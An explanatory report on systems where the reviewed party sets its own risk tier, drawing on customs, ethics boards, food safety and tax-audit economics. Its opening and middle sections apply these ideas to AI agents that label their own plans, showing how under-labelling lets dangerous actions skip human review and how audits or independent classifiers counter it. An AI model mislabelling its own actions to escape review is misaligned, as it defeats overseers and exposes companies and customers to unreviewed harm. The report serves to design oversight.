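# When the Reviewed Party Sets Its Own Risk Tier

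## What it means to assign your own risk tier

Few review bodies can examine every case in full. Most sort cases into risk tiers, which determine how much scrutiny each case gets, and reserve close attention for the top tier. Product regulators, ethics boards and customs services work this way, and companies that run AI agents have more recently started to. Many of these systems leave the sorting to the reviewed party, meaning whoever proposes the product, report, plan or action under review.

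Suppose an AI agent, an AI model that plans and carries out actions through software tools, proposes 1,000 plans a day for a company, such as refunds, database changes, messages to customers, and new code. Fifty of them are high-risk. The staff don't have time to read all 1,000, so the agent marks the risk of each plan, the staff read only those marked high, and the rest run immediately. If the agent marks every plan correctly, the staff read 50 and skip 950. If it marks only 40 of the 50 as high, ten high-risk plans run without review, and the staff notice only that they have slightly fewer plans to read.

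The numbers are invented, but real agents also produce many harmless actions and a few serious ones. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single structured requests to run a command or use a tool) by agents built on its Claude models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. These figures are rough because Claude itself classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see any later reviews by its customers.

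Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale" in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It advises organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. A person or system must still decide before each action whether it is high-stakes.

Choosing a plan's risk tier is easy to confuse with judging whether the plan meets that tier's requirements. The tier determines how closely the plan is reviewed, and the judgment depends on what the review finds. The two can go wrong separately. A reviewer may wrongly approve a plan to delete a customer database that was correctly marked high risk, but a person at least had the chance to stop it. If the agent marks the same plan low risk, nobody asks whether it is acceptable, because the low tier doesn't require that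 check. An error about the tier is therefore more likely to go unnoticed than an error about the requirements.

### Choosing, certifying and reporting

Self-classification means that the reviewed party chooses its own risk tier. Airline passengers do this at customs. In 1971 the Customs Co-operation Council, now the World Customs Organization, recommended that major airports offer arriving passengers two channels. Travellers carrying only goods free of duty and restrictions take the green one, and everybody else takes the red. Only red-channel passengers have to complete customs formalities, but officers may spot-check passengers in the green channel. Spot-checks are a simple form of audit, which is a later or sampled check of whether the label was right. The World Customs Organization's *Guidelines on Dual-Channel Systems in Airports* advise countries to legislate so that entering the green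 channel counts as a statutory declaration. A passenger who makes a false declaration risks prosecution and the loss of the goods.

Self-certification means that the reviewed party declares that it meets a tier's requirements, whoever chose the tier. British employees do this after a short illness. According to the UK government's guide *Taking sick leave*, someone off work for seven days or less needs no medical proof, though the employer can ask them to confirm that they were sick. After more than seven days in a row, including weekends and bank holidays, they need a "fit note" from a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or similar professional. Employees vouch for their own illness but don't set the seven-day limit. A dishonest employee can invent an illness, but would find it hard to pass off a three-week absence as a three-day one because the employer knows how long they were away.

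In self-reporting, the reviewed party supplies the facts and someone else uses them to work out its obligations. A household that sends in its own gas or electricity reading is self-reporting, since the supplier works out the bill. Under the British rules summarised in Ofgem's *Licence guide* (2017), a supplier must take all reasonable steps to bill from accurate readings and to get a new reading if it doubts a customer's figure. The meter also keeps counting, so any units a customer leaves out this quarter show up in the next honest reading. A traveller who makes a false customs declaration faces no similar check after leaving the airport.

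Real systems often mix these arrangements, and people use the names loosely. The useful test is whether the reviewed party controls the label, the claim of compliance, or only the raw facts.

### Who else could set the tier

The reviewing side, rather than the reviewed party, can assign the risk tier. In the United States, research on human subjects normally goes before an institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee, unless it falls into an exempt category. Federal regulations do not specify who decides that a study is exempt, and an institution may lawfully leave the decision to the study's own investigator. The Office for Human Research Protections, part of the US health department (HHS), has long recommended against this because the investigator has a conflict of interest. It advises institutions to name the people who make the decision, give them enough information to decide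 correctly, and record the exemption category for later audit. HHS retains final authority over the decision for research that it conducts or supports.

A fixed rule can also assign the tier. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for agents in large companies, gives every tool a registered risk level of 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical). Circumstances at run time add to that number, and a total of 2 or more requires approval. For example, creating one support ticket counts as low risk, but creating 50 in a batch counts as medium. If circumstances can only raise the number, the registered level acts as a floor, a minimum tier fixed by rule that the reviewed party cannot go below. The agent's opinion of its own action does not affect the total. However, a rule weighs only the factors its designers thought to list.

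*Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a variation in which a separate "orchestrator" applies the rule. The orchestrator scores each task on signals such as the type of operation, the number of objects it touches and whether it crosses from one domain into another. Cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.60 divide the scores into three tiers. If the worker agent selects a tool that can change data during a task in the lightest tier, the task moves to a higher one. Only the orchestrator may lower the tier again. The worker "cannot self-certify reduced risk", or, in this report's terms, cannot self-classify downwards. The orchestrator is an example of an independent classifier, meaning a model or rule, separate from the proposing agent, that decides whether an action needs approval.

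The remaining candidate for assigning the tier is an outside body. Under European chemicals law, independent experts agree a "harmonised classification" for some substances at European level, according to HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator. Suppliers classify all other substances and all mixtures. Great Britain has its own mandatory list, and suppliers there apply internationally agreed criteria to classify chemicals the list doesn't cover. The British regulator does not approve or vet these classifications, according to HSE's *How does classification work?*, though it may look into one if a problem comes up. Classification matters because a supplier whose chemical is not hazardous generally has nothing more to do.

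### Why leave it to the reviewed party

The strongest practical reason for self-classification is that sorting also takes attention. Somebody has to look at a case to put it in the right tier, and if the reviewers do this, they use up the time that the tiers were meant to save. A company whose staff read all 1,000 plans to find the 50 dangerous ones has not reduced its reading. The Customs Co-operation Council (1972) made this argument when it extended the two-channel system to sea passengers, reasoning that authorities could deal with growing numbers of travellers without a matching growth in staff and without making controls less effective.

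Self-classification is also quick. Despite its doubts about investigators, the US research office describes a version it could accept, in which the investigator answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, files it with the institution and starts the study at once, without prior review. The office cares most about whether the procedure leads to correct determinations. Such a checklist shifts the investigator partway from self-classification to self-reporting, because the investigator supplies the answers and the form determines the classification.

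The reviewed party also starts out knowing much more about the case than a reviewer does. A food company knows what it puts in its products, and an agent can see the task and the steps that led to a command. But the party may not know the criteria for assigning a tier. The research office lists investigators' "lack of detailed knowledge of the regulations" as a problem alongside their conflict of interest. The customs recommendations address the same concern by calling for posters and leaflets about what the green channel permits. They also place the choice after baggage collection, so that passengers have all their bags with them when they decide.

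The reviewer can give up a lot in return. Since 1958, American manufacturers have been able to conclude for themselves that a food ingredient is "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*, notes that this conclusion exempts the ingredient from mandatory review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. Companies did not have to tell the FDA about these conclusions. By March 2025 the agency had filed more than 1,200 voluntary notices, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), but at least 1,000 substances had already entered the food supply without one by 2011. That second figure is only a minimum, and a regulator cannot sample conclusions it does not know about, so it cannot estimate how many are wrong.

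In August 2026 HHS announced a proposed FDA rule, with public comments open until December 9. Under the rule, manufacturers would still draw the conclusion themselves, but they would have to notify the FDA.

### Errors in both directions

Under-classification places a case in a lower tier than its true risk warrants, whether by intent, bias or mistake. Over-classification places it in a higher one. Both can occur at the same institution. In *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019), an IRB operations supervisor at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia says that investigators submit some studies for expedited review when they could be exempt, and may also seek exemption for studies that should undergo expedited review.

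Under-classification and over-classification harm different people. When a risky study skips review, the harm falls on its participants, and when an agent's dangerous plan runs without review, it falls on the company that loses its records or on that company's customers. The party that chose the label may be unaffected unless someone traces the harm back to it. Over-classification first burdens the reviewed party with delay and paperwork, which is the root of the incentive problem discussed in the next section. It also burdens reviewers and everyone else in the queue. The World Customs Organization warns that congestion in the red channel is "a disincentive to passengers to choose it", so travellers who choose red needlessly make it more tempting for others to choose green when they should not.

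The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it stops. When the check is the agent's own marking, and the agent marks 40 of the 50 dangerous plans as high, its false-negative rate is 20%. If it also marks 95 of the 950 harmless plans as high, its false-positive rate is 10%. The staff then receive 135 plans, about seven in ten of which are harmless. Because dangerous plans are rare, even a fairly careful labeller can fill most of the queue with false alarms, and a tired reader may start to approve plans without checking them properly.

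### Proposing, evaluating and executing

One influential design for AI systems separates making plans from judging them. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues against giving a large task to a single opaque agent that plans, acts and reports on itself. He proposes instead that generative models suggest a variety of plans, diverse critics help choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps. These are roles, and the same highly capable model could in principle fill any or all of them. Control comes from monitoring and evaluation that are independent of the proposer. *Faramesh* (2026), an architecture for controlling agents, builds a similar separation into software. It treats a proposal as reversible and untrusted, and requires every action to pass an authorization step before it reaches a real system. That step comes after the last point at which the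 agent's reasoning can influence the proposed action.

A self-assigned tier weakens this separation because the proposer decides whether the evaluator looks. However independent and skilled the reviewers are, they can stop only the plans that reach them. Suppose the agent labels 80% of dangerous plans high-risk and the reviewers stop 95% of the dangerous plans they read. Together they stop 76% of all dangerous plans. Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 80%, so past a certain point the company gains more by improving the labels than by improving the review. The label also comes from the agent's reasoning, so it is as untrusted as the plan it describes.

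## Why the lower tier is tempting, and what makes an honest label pay

A low label spares the reviewed party the delay and expense of high-tier review, which it would bear even if its case passed. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, mostly with taxpayers, who can save money by understating their income. Their models show how often a reviewer must check low labels, and how large the penalty for a false one must be, before honest labelling becomes the party's better choice.

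### The price of a false label

If a reviewed party knows its case belongs in the high tier and labels it high, it bears the burden of high-tier review, c, which includes both money and delay. If it labels the case low, it bears no burden unless an audit detects the false label. The reviewer audits a share p of low labels, and an audit of a false label detects it with probability d, so the chance of detection is p × d. After detection, the party must go through high-tier review and also bear a penalty F, for a total burden of c + F.

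On average, then, a false low label costs p × d × (c + F). A party that cares only about its average cost labels honestly when

c ≤ p × d × (c + F).

Suppose that review costs 10, the penalty is 90 and an audit always detects a false label (d = 1). An honest label costs 10, while a false one costs 100 (the review plus the penalty) if it is audited, which happens with probability p. If the reviewer audits 5% of low labels, a false label costs 5 on average, so the party does better by lying. At 10% the two choices cost the same, and economists usually assume that the party then tells the truth, so a 10% audit rate is enough. If audits detect only half of the false labels, the rate has to double to 20%.

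Without a penalty (F = 0), the condition becomes c ≤ p × d × c, which holds only when p × d equals 1, meaning the reviewer checks every low label and never misses a false one. If an organisation responds to a wrong label only by moving the case up a tier, a reviewed party loses nothing by trying a false low label, because it risks only the review it was trying to avoid.

The table gives the audit rate that makes an honest label pay when review costs 10.

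| Penalty F | Audits detect every false label | Audits detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no rate is enough |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 90 | 10% | 20% |
| 990 | 1% | 2% |

The required audit rate also depends on c, the cost of review. If review costs 30 and the penalty stays at 90, the reviewer must audit 25% of low labels. Riskier cases usually face longer and more expensive reviews, so a single audit rate and penalty can deter false labels on moderate cases while leaving them profitable on the most dangerous ones.

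The condition closely resembles one from the best-known early model of tax evasion, which Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972. They treated unreported income as a risky investment that pays off if the tax authority doesn't notice it. *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo's later review of the theory, gives the rule that hiding some income is worthwhile whenever t > p × θ, where t is the tax rate, p is the chance of detection, and θ is the rate the taxpayer pays on hidden income after detection. Here t corresponds to c, and θ to c + F. If θ is twice t, hiding some income is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one half, which matches the second row of the table.

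A taxpayer, however, can hide just a little income, while a party choosing between two tiers must either label honestly or lie. In Sandmo's model, a dislike of risk affects how much a taxpayer hides, but not whether the taxpayer hides anything. With only two tiers, a cautious party may be honest even when lying would leave it slightly better off on average. The lack of middle options also makes behaviour change abruptly. Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998) note in their research survey, *Tax Compliance*, that reporting can be extremely sensitive to the audit rate when only a few reports are possible. In the worked example, every calculating party lies at an audit rate of 9% and none does at 11%.

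Reviewers can also raise d. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) points out that an audit may fail to uncover hidden income, so the chance of detection is usually below the chance of an audit. But where employers and banks send their own figures to the tax authority, matching those figures against tax returns makes detection nearly certain with hardly any audits. A company could likewise compare an agent's label with the list of tools that the plan would use. Cursory audits might barely raise d, which may be one reason Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) find that audits by letter sometimes reduce later compliance while face-to-face audits generally raise it.

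### A label that nobody checks

If the reviewer never audited and let through every case labeled low, every party would label its case low, because the label would carry no penalty and the low tier demands less of them. In the 1,000-plan example, all 1,000 plans would be marked low, including the 50 dangerous ones. The reviewer would already know that 5% of the plans were dangerous and would learn nothing more from the labels.

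Economists call a message that costs nothing to send and that nobody can verify "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender who sends such a message to a receiver, whose decision affects both of them. They showed that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges its information falls into. The closer the two sides' interests, the finer those ranges can be.

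The standard worked example of their model applies easily to risk tiers. Suppose a case's true risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The reviewer wants scrutiny equal to the risk, the reviewed party wants 0.1 less, and each side is worse off the further the actual scrutiny is from what it wants. Two labels can then work, but the boundary between them is at 0.7 instead of the midpoint. The reviewer learns to apply scrutiny at the middle of each label's range, which is 0.35 for low and 0.85 for high. A party whose risk is exactly 0.7 wants scrutiny of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either label. Parties below the boundary choose low and parties above it choose high.

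The labels carry some information in this case, though the low label covers 70% of cases. If the party wants 0.2 less scrutiny, the boundary moves to 0.9. At 0.25 or more, no boundary works, and the reviewer does best to ignore the label. If a party wants the low tier whatever its true risk, its preferences are even further from the reviewer's, so its label conveys nothing when mislabeling carries no penalty.

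Cheap talk is only one way to model communication. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another, which assumes that information is verifiable, so a party can withhold it but cannot lie. A reviewer can move towards that case by asking for something checkable along with the label, such as a test result or the exact commands an agent intends to run.

### Checking the claim that favours the claimant

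Ordinary triage, like the red channel at customs, directs checks at people who declare a high risk, so a party that wants to avoid attention will declare a low one. In economic theories of auditing, the auditor instead checks people whose reports work in their own favour.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor who finances a firm's project when only the firm knows how much the project earned. The investor can pay to have the firm's books audited. If the payment to the investor depended on an unaudited report, the firm would always report whichever result required the smallest payment. The payment therefore has to be fixed whenever there is no audit. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. A firm that repays the agreed sum is not audited, and a firm that says it earned too little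 to repay is. Insurance works the same way, since the insurer investigates only people who claim a loss.

Townsend at first assumed that every low declared result triggers an audit, then gave an example in which auditing only some of them does better. The threat of an audit still keeps firms honest, and the parties pay for fewer audits. He acknowledged that this weakened his earlier results.

Tax theory has a similar rule. *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) compares random audits with a cut-off rule, under which the authority audits only people who report income below a set level. The cut-off rule did at least as well as random audits, and with lump-sum taxes and fines it was the cheapest way to obtain truthful reports. Andreoni and colleagues describe a version in which the authority audits reports below the cut-off with probability 1/(1 +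 θ), where θ is the penalty as a multiple of the evaded tax. A penalty of nine times the tax therefore gives the 10% audit rate in the worked example. They report that the typical US civil penalty was 20% of the underpayment, or 75% for fraud, which would require auditing 83% and 57% of low reports respectively.

Under the cut-off rule, everyone whose true income is above the cut-off reports exactly the cut-off amount and runs no risk of an audit. Similarly, in a system with three tiers, dangerous cases would move to the middle tier if the reviewer audited only the lowest.

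Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derive audit rates that close this gap. In their scheme, people report which of several harmful acts they committed, and each report carries its own charge. The enforcement authority most often examines people who report no harm, examines others less often the greater the harm they report, and never examines those who report the worst acts. To apply this to tiers, suppose that a low label costs the party 0, a medium label 4 and a high label 10, and that a party caught lying pays 100 in total. The reviewer must then audit 10% of low labels and 6.25% of medium ones so that a party with a high-risk case gains nothing from either false label.

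Kaplow and Shavell's main point is that self-reporting lowers the cost of enforcement. Suppose 200 of 1,000 factories have spilled chemicals. The authority inspects 10% of the factories at random and imposes a fine of 100 on each offender it finds, so a factory with a spill expects to pay 10. If the authority also offers a fixed charge of 10 to any factory that reports its own spill, the expected penalty stays the same, and so does the deterrent. The 200 offenders report themselves, and the authority needs to inspect only 10% of the other 800, which takes 80 inspections instead of 100. Factories that dislike risk also benefit from the certainty of a fixed charge.

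Processing reports also costs money, which can cancel the saving. If the authority examines 10% of people, self-reporting saves money only when an examination costs more than nine times as much as processing a report. Self-reporting also doesn't help when enforcement already means watching everybody, as police do at the roadside. A company whose software already inspects every command before it runs would gain little from asking the agent for a label.

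In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, a report closes the case, but in self-classification a high label opens a review. With honest labels and a 10% audit rate, the company's staff read the 50 plans marked high and 95 of the 950 marked low, 145 in all. That is more reading than the 50 plans in the original example, but it stops every dangerous plan if the reviewers make no mistakes. If the staff ignored the labels and read 145 plans at random, they would find about seven of the 50 dangerous ones. The labels help the staff choose which plans to read, but the staff need the 95 audits to be able to trust the labels.

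An imperfect audit may wrongly condemn an honest party. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, everyone punished for a false report is innocent, because the guilty have already confessed. With tiers, such errors can lead to over-classification. Suppose the reviewer audits every low label, wrongly rejects 20% of the honest ones and charges 100 for each rejection. An honest low label then costs 20 on average, so parties with harmless cases would rather pay 10 for the high tier.

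### Why the low pool still looks clean

Suppose the agent marks 25 of the 50 dangerous plans low, along with all 950 harmless ones. About 2.6% of the 975 plans in the low pool are then dangerous, compared with 5% of the whole day's output. The staff also see 25 plans marked high, all correctly. Nothing they see in their ordinary work suggests a problem.

Spot checks may not reveal it either. Someone who reads ten random plans from the low pool has about a 77% chance of finding no dangerous one. Even if an agent marked everything low, 95% of the plans in the pool would be harmless. A manager told that 97% of low labels are correct may be reassured, although half of the dangerous plans ran without review.

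The company can compare the number of dangerous plans the agent missed with the number it marked high. If an estimated 2.6% of 975 low-labelled plans are dangerous, the agent missed about 25. It marked another 25 dangerous plans high, so its false-negative rate is about 50%. Rarer dangers are harder to detect. About 0.8% of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible. If an agent hid half of such calls, only about 0.4% of the calls in the low pool would be irreversible. The later section on checks and limits covers how many cases an audit needs to examine.

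### Honest, uncertain and reputable parties

The model so far assumes that a party lies whenever lying leaves it better off, but many people don't. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2007), in *Why do people pay taxes*, calculate that actual audit and penalty rates leave an expected return on evasion of between 91% and 98.5%. The standard theory therefore predicts that every taxpayer will hide some income, but only about 30% do.

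Sandmo discusses several explanations. Taxpayers may overestimate the chance of detection, and their decision depends on the chance they perceive. Others may fear the stigma of exposure, which has the same effect as a larger F. A bad conscience, which Sandmo describes as a "conscience tax" on evasion, differs from stigma because it hurts even when nobody finds out. If a false label causes the party discomfort equivalent to a loss of 5, the audit rate needed in the worked example falls from 10% to 5%. If the discomfort is equivalent to 10, the reviewer needs no audits.

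Sandmo also warns against reading too much into the tax figures. Employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax authority, so many workers have little opportunity to cheat. A high rate of honest returns is therefore weak evidence that people will label their own cases honestly when nobody else supplies the facts.

An unchecked label is still informative if some parties are honest. If half of the parties with dangerous plans tell the truth regardless, 25 of the 50 dangerous plans are marked high, and the low pool is again 2.6% dangerous instead of 5%. But the 25 still marked low come from the parties least inclined to be honest. Competition may also reduce honesty, since an honest company pays 10 on every dangerous plan and a dishonest rival avoids that cost.

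Honest parties can be wrong, too. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that does not know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A penalty for false labels does not deter a party that believes its label is true, though it may encourage the party to check.

A 10% audit rate is weak when a party is unsure of its tier, which is more common than being certain or having no idea. Suppose a party thinks its case is high-risk with probability q. It loses 10 by choosing a high label and, if audits are perfect, an average of q × p × 100 by choosing a low one, where p is the audit rate. At an audit rate of 10%, the party has reason to choose the high label only if q is 100%. At 20%, it must be at least half sure, and a party with a 10% suspicion will choose the high tier only if the reviewer audits every low label. An audit rate that stops deliberate lies can therefore still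 let a party settle every doubtful case in its own favour. Many real tier decisions are judgment calls, so a reviewer who wants caution needs more audits, heavier penalties or a rule that doubtful cases go in the higher tier.

A reviewer can also penalize a party that returns often by reviewing its later cases more strictly. Suppose that, after a false label, the reviewer puts the party's next 20 cases through high-tier review whatever their risk. If those cases are all harmless, the sanction costs the party 200 in unnecessary reviews. Even with no fine, the required audit rate is then 10/(10 + 200), or about 5%. A company can't fine an AI agent, which has no money to lose, but it can withdraw the agent's permission to run low-tier plans without review. The threat deters false labels only if the agent's choices respond to it, or if whoever builds the agent bears the cost and corrects its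 behaviour. The threat is also weak against a party that expects to appear only once or can return under another name.

### A proposer who shares the harm

In the basic model, the party loses nothing when its dangerous plan goes wrong. If it bears part of the damage, it can be better off labeling the plan honestly even without an audit. Suppose review costs the party 10 and would prevent an average loss of 200 on a dangerous plan. If the party bears 5% of that loss, its share is also 10, so with any larger share it will prefer to be reviewed. Smaller harms require a larger share, so a party may label its most destructive plans honestly and still hide plans that would cause moderate damage.

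Shared harm is a weaker safeguard when the party underestimates the danger or has too little to lose. A manager who believes a plan is safe expects no loss to share, and a company that could go bankrupt cannot lose more than it owns. Kaplow and Shavell likewise note that a person's wealth may limit the largest possible sanction. Raising the penalty lets the reviewer audit less, but a penalty of 990 will not deter a party with only 100 to lose.

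### A reviewer who cannot promise to audit

The formula also depends on the reviewer actually auditing 10% of low labels. Suppose the policy works and every dangerous plan arrives marked high. Audits of low labels then find only harmless plans, so the audits look like wasted work. A manager who needs to save money will drop them, and once the reviewed parties notice, they will again gain from false labels.

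Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, in *The Tax Compliance Game*, argued for treating law enforcement as an interaction in which the authority and taxpayers respond to each other's behaviour. Andreoni and colleagues distinguish tax agencies that can commit to an audit rule before people file from agencies that choose whom to audit afterwards. The second kind audits only when it expects to find enough evasion to cover the cost, so if everyone were honest, it would stop auditing and some people would start to evade.

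Suppose that an audit costs the reviewer 1 unit, always detects a false label, and that catching one is worth 50 units. Auditing is then worthwhile only if at least 2% of low labels are false. At equilibrium, the share of false labels is about 2%, which leaves around 19 of the 50 dangerous plans in the low pool. The reviewer audits just often enough that the parties do equally well by lying or being honest. A bigger penalty would not reduce the 19, because the reviewer would audit less. Tax agencies are in a better position because they collect the penalties themselves. In the tax model that Andreoni and colleagues describe, taxpayers understate their income by less when the penalty is higher, and by more when audits cost more.

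Commitment is at least partly possible in practice. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) list Australia, Greece, Mexico, France and Israel among the countries that have selectively disclosed their audit rules to taxpayers. A company can commit more simply by fixing the audit rate in advance and choosing the plans to audit at random. It also has to judge its auditors by how many low labels they check and how thoroughly, rather than by how many errors they find, because they will find the fewest errors when the policy is working.

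## Reporting your own liability: tax returns

Income tax depends on facts that the taxpayer supplies. American taxpayers add up their income, deductions and credits for the year, then work out the tax. In Denmark the tax authority, SKAT, sends out a partly completed return in mid-March, and the taxpayer can correct it until May 1. In both countries the law fixes the rates, so two people with the same figures owe the same amount.

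Filing a tax return is mostly self-reporting rather than self-classification. Taxpayers don't choose their tax bracket, and anyone who wants a lower one has to misstate an amount that an employer or bank may also have recorded. A party that sets its own risk tier may only have to read a vague criterion generously to get a lower one. Tax is still a useful comparison because tax authorities have measured for decades how often people's reports about themselves are wrong.

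### The Danish experiment

The most careful of these measurements comes from Kleven and colleagues, who ran an experiment with SKAT on a random sample of 42,784 people. Of these, 17,764 were self-employed and 25,020 were employees, a group that also included pensioners and the unemployed. The researchers weighted the results to represent all Danish filers.

For returns filed in 2007, SKAT set out to audit a randomly chosen half of the sample. The taxpayers did not know this when they filed. The auditors examined every item on each return, which took 21% of the resources SKAT spent on audits that year. SKAT did not audit the other half, even when a return would normally have triggered an audit. The auditors could not reach everyone in the audit group, since some people had died or left the country, but they covered 98.7% of the employees and 92% of the self-employed.

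Average net income was about 206,000 kroner, or $40,000, and the audits raised it by 3,744 kroner, or 1.8%. Nearly all of the errors were in income that only the taxpayer had reported to SKAT. Taxpayers had evaded about 37% of that income, compared with about 0.3% of income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, had also reported. Both rates are lower bounds because they include only what the auditors found. The overall rate was low because third parties reported 95% of all income. These numbers come from the 2010 working paper. The abstract of the article by Kleven and colleagues, published in 2011, describes the two rates as "close to zero" and "substantial".

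SKAT assigned audits at random but could not assign third-party reporting at random, so the gap between 0.3% and 37% might partly reflect differences between people. Perhaps those who choose self-employment are more willing to cheat. The researchers found that gender, age, marital status, church membership and place of residence had very little effect compared with having self-reported income.

The second stage gives stronger evidence that the chance of detection matters. A month before the 2008 deadline, SKAT randomly divided employees from both halves of the sample into three equal groups. One group received letters saying that SKAT would certainly audit their returns, another received letters saying that it would audit half of the people in their group, and the third received no letter. Those who received letters were more likely to raise the income on their partly completed returns, and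 the certain threat had a larger effect than the 50% threat. People whom SKAT had audited the year before also declared more income than those it had not audited. Neither the audits nor the letters changed the income that third parties reported, which was already almost entirely correct.

For administrative reasons, SKAT did not send letters to the self-employed, so the letters show how employees respond to a threat but not how people with the most to hide respond.

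Kleven and colleagues explain these results by changing one assumption in the standard model of evasion. In the simplest version, the chance of detection is the same however much a person hides. They let it rise with the amount hidden, so that a taxpayer stops hiding more income when

p × (1 + θ) × (1 + ε) = 1.

Here p is the chance of detection, θ is the penalty as a share of the evaded tax, and ε is the percentage rise in the chance of detection when hidden income rises by 1%. With a 10% chance of detection and no penalty, the taxpayer stops hiding more income when ε reaches 9. The chance of detection can rise that steeply when people who have hidden all their cash earnings start to hide their wages, because the employer has already reported those. Overall honesty can therefore be high despite low penalties and rare audits, as long as someone else has a record of most income.

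### How visible the income is

American data show the same pattern. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) groups income by "visibility", meaning how much of it third parties report or withhold tax from. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), taxpayers in 2014–2016 misreported 1% of income when third parties reported it and withheld tax, 6% when third parties reported it but didn't withhold tax, and 55% when there was little or no third-party reporting.

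The last group includes the earnings of sole proprietors, people who run an unincorporated business alone, such as many plumbers and gig workers. Of 21.5 million people who reported such income, about 65% reported too little, by an average of $13,500, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Another 28% reported the right amount, and 7.5% reported too much, by an average of $3,500. These figures cover only the errors that auditors detected. The over-reporting suggests that some errors are honest mistakes, although most errors saved the filer money.

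In *Individual Income Tax Compliance and Information Reporting*, Phillips (2014) used American audits from 2001 and found that many taxpayers left out all of the income that nobody else reported. But most of those who cheated left out only part of this income, especially if they had a lot of it. This fits the idea that a larger omission attracts more attention. A party that fills in a risk questionnaire can likewise understate its risk in just a few answers.

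### Why the sample has to be random

Tax authorities choose most audits because a return looks suspicious. This is a sensible way to recover money but a poor way to find out how many returns are wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 returns are false, and auditors find 120 false returns among the 200 that software ranks as most suspicious. The 60% error rate shows the authority that its software is good at choosing returns, but the authority still knows very little about the other 9,800. If the rate rises to 70% next year, taxpayers may have become less honest, or the software may have improved.

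If the authority instead audits 400 returns at random, it will find about 40 false ones. It can then estimate that roughly 7% to 13% of all returns are false, including those that no software would have flagged. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) acknowledges that its ordinary audits find a higher rate of errors than exists in the population, because the agency selects returns by risk. It has no random sample for small companies, so it uses statistical models to correct for the selection. For individual income tax, its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns. The program samples some groups more heavily than others, but the IRS knows the sampling rates and can adjust for them.

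The IRS cut its random sample from about 45,000 returns in 2001 to about 4,000 a year, citing a lack of resources. A sample that small can easily miss the few very rich taxpayers who hide enormous sums, and the IRS says this could make its estimate too low.

Auditors also miss some underreporting in the returns they do read. The IRS estimates how much by comparing examiners with one another and calculating what a hypothetical best examiner would have found in each return. Adding the missed amounts raises the estimated annual tax lost to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion, so nearly half of the total is an estimate of what auditors overlooked. For sole proprietors, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion.

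The corrected estimate is too low if even the best examiner misses a certain trick, and it may be too high if some examiners wrongly report errors. The IRS told GAO that it cannot easily test the method by auditing the same taxpayer twice. In one IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and ordinary examiners reviewed the same returns, and the two groups generally flagged different problems.

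Audits are also bad at establishing intent. GAO reports that the IRS lacks the data to separate deliberate evasion from carelessness or confusion about the law. GAO's own estimate of deliberate evasion, in *Tax Fraud* (2026), ranges from $116 billion to $304 billion a year. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a wrong risk label often won't know whether the error was deliberate.

### What the newest figures rest on

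In its latest figures, for tax year 2022, the IRS projects that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time and that it will never collect $606 billion of this. Underreporting accounts for about 77% of the $696 billion. The rest comes from taxpayers who filed late or not at all, or who reported their tax correctly but didn't pay it on time. The IRS also projects that taxpayers paid 85% of what they owed voluntarily and on time, almost the same share as in earlier years.

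That stability does not show whether taxpayers have become more or less honest, because the IRS applied error rates measured in 2014–2016 to the amounts that people reported for 2022. Some rates are older: those for large corporations come from audits of tax years 2005–2011, and those for employment taxes from 2008–2010. The IRS (2024) announcement attributed the growth in the gap to a larger economy and changes in the sources of income, "not a change in taxpayer behavior". But the method assumes that behaviour within each category of income stayed the same, so it could not have detected a change. The fuller IRS report is more careful and states that the projections are not predictions of compliance behaviour.

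No newer figures exist. The IRS had planned an update for autumn 2025, but EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported on November 17, 2026 that it had still not appeared. Barry Johnson, who formerly led the IRS's research on the tax gap, argues in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the delay makes it harder to tell how recent staffing and legal changes have affected compliance. The agency's chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are and is reviewing the method. Measuring errors properly is slow even without delays. The IRS published its estimate for 2014–2016 six years after the last of those tax years because it first had to select the returns, finish the audits and check the results.

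### When the taxpayer does choose the category

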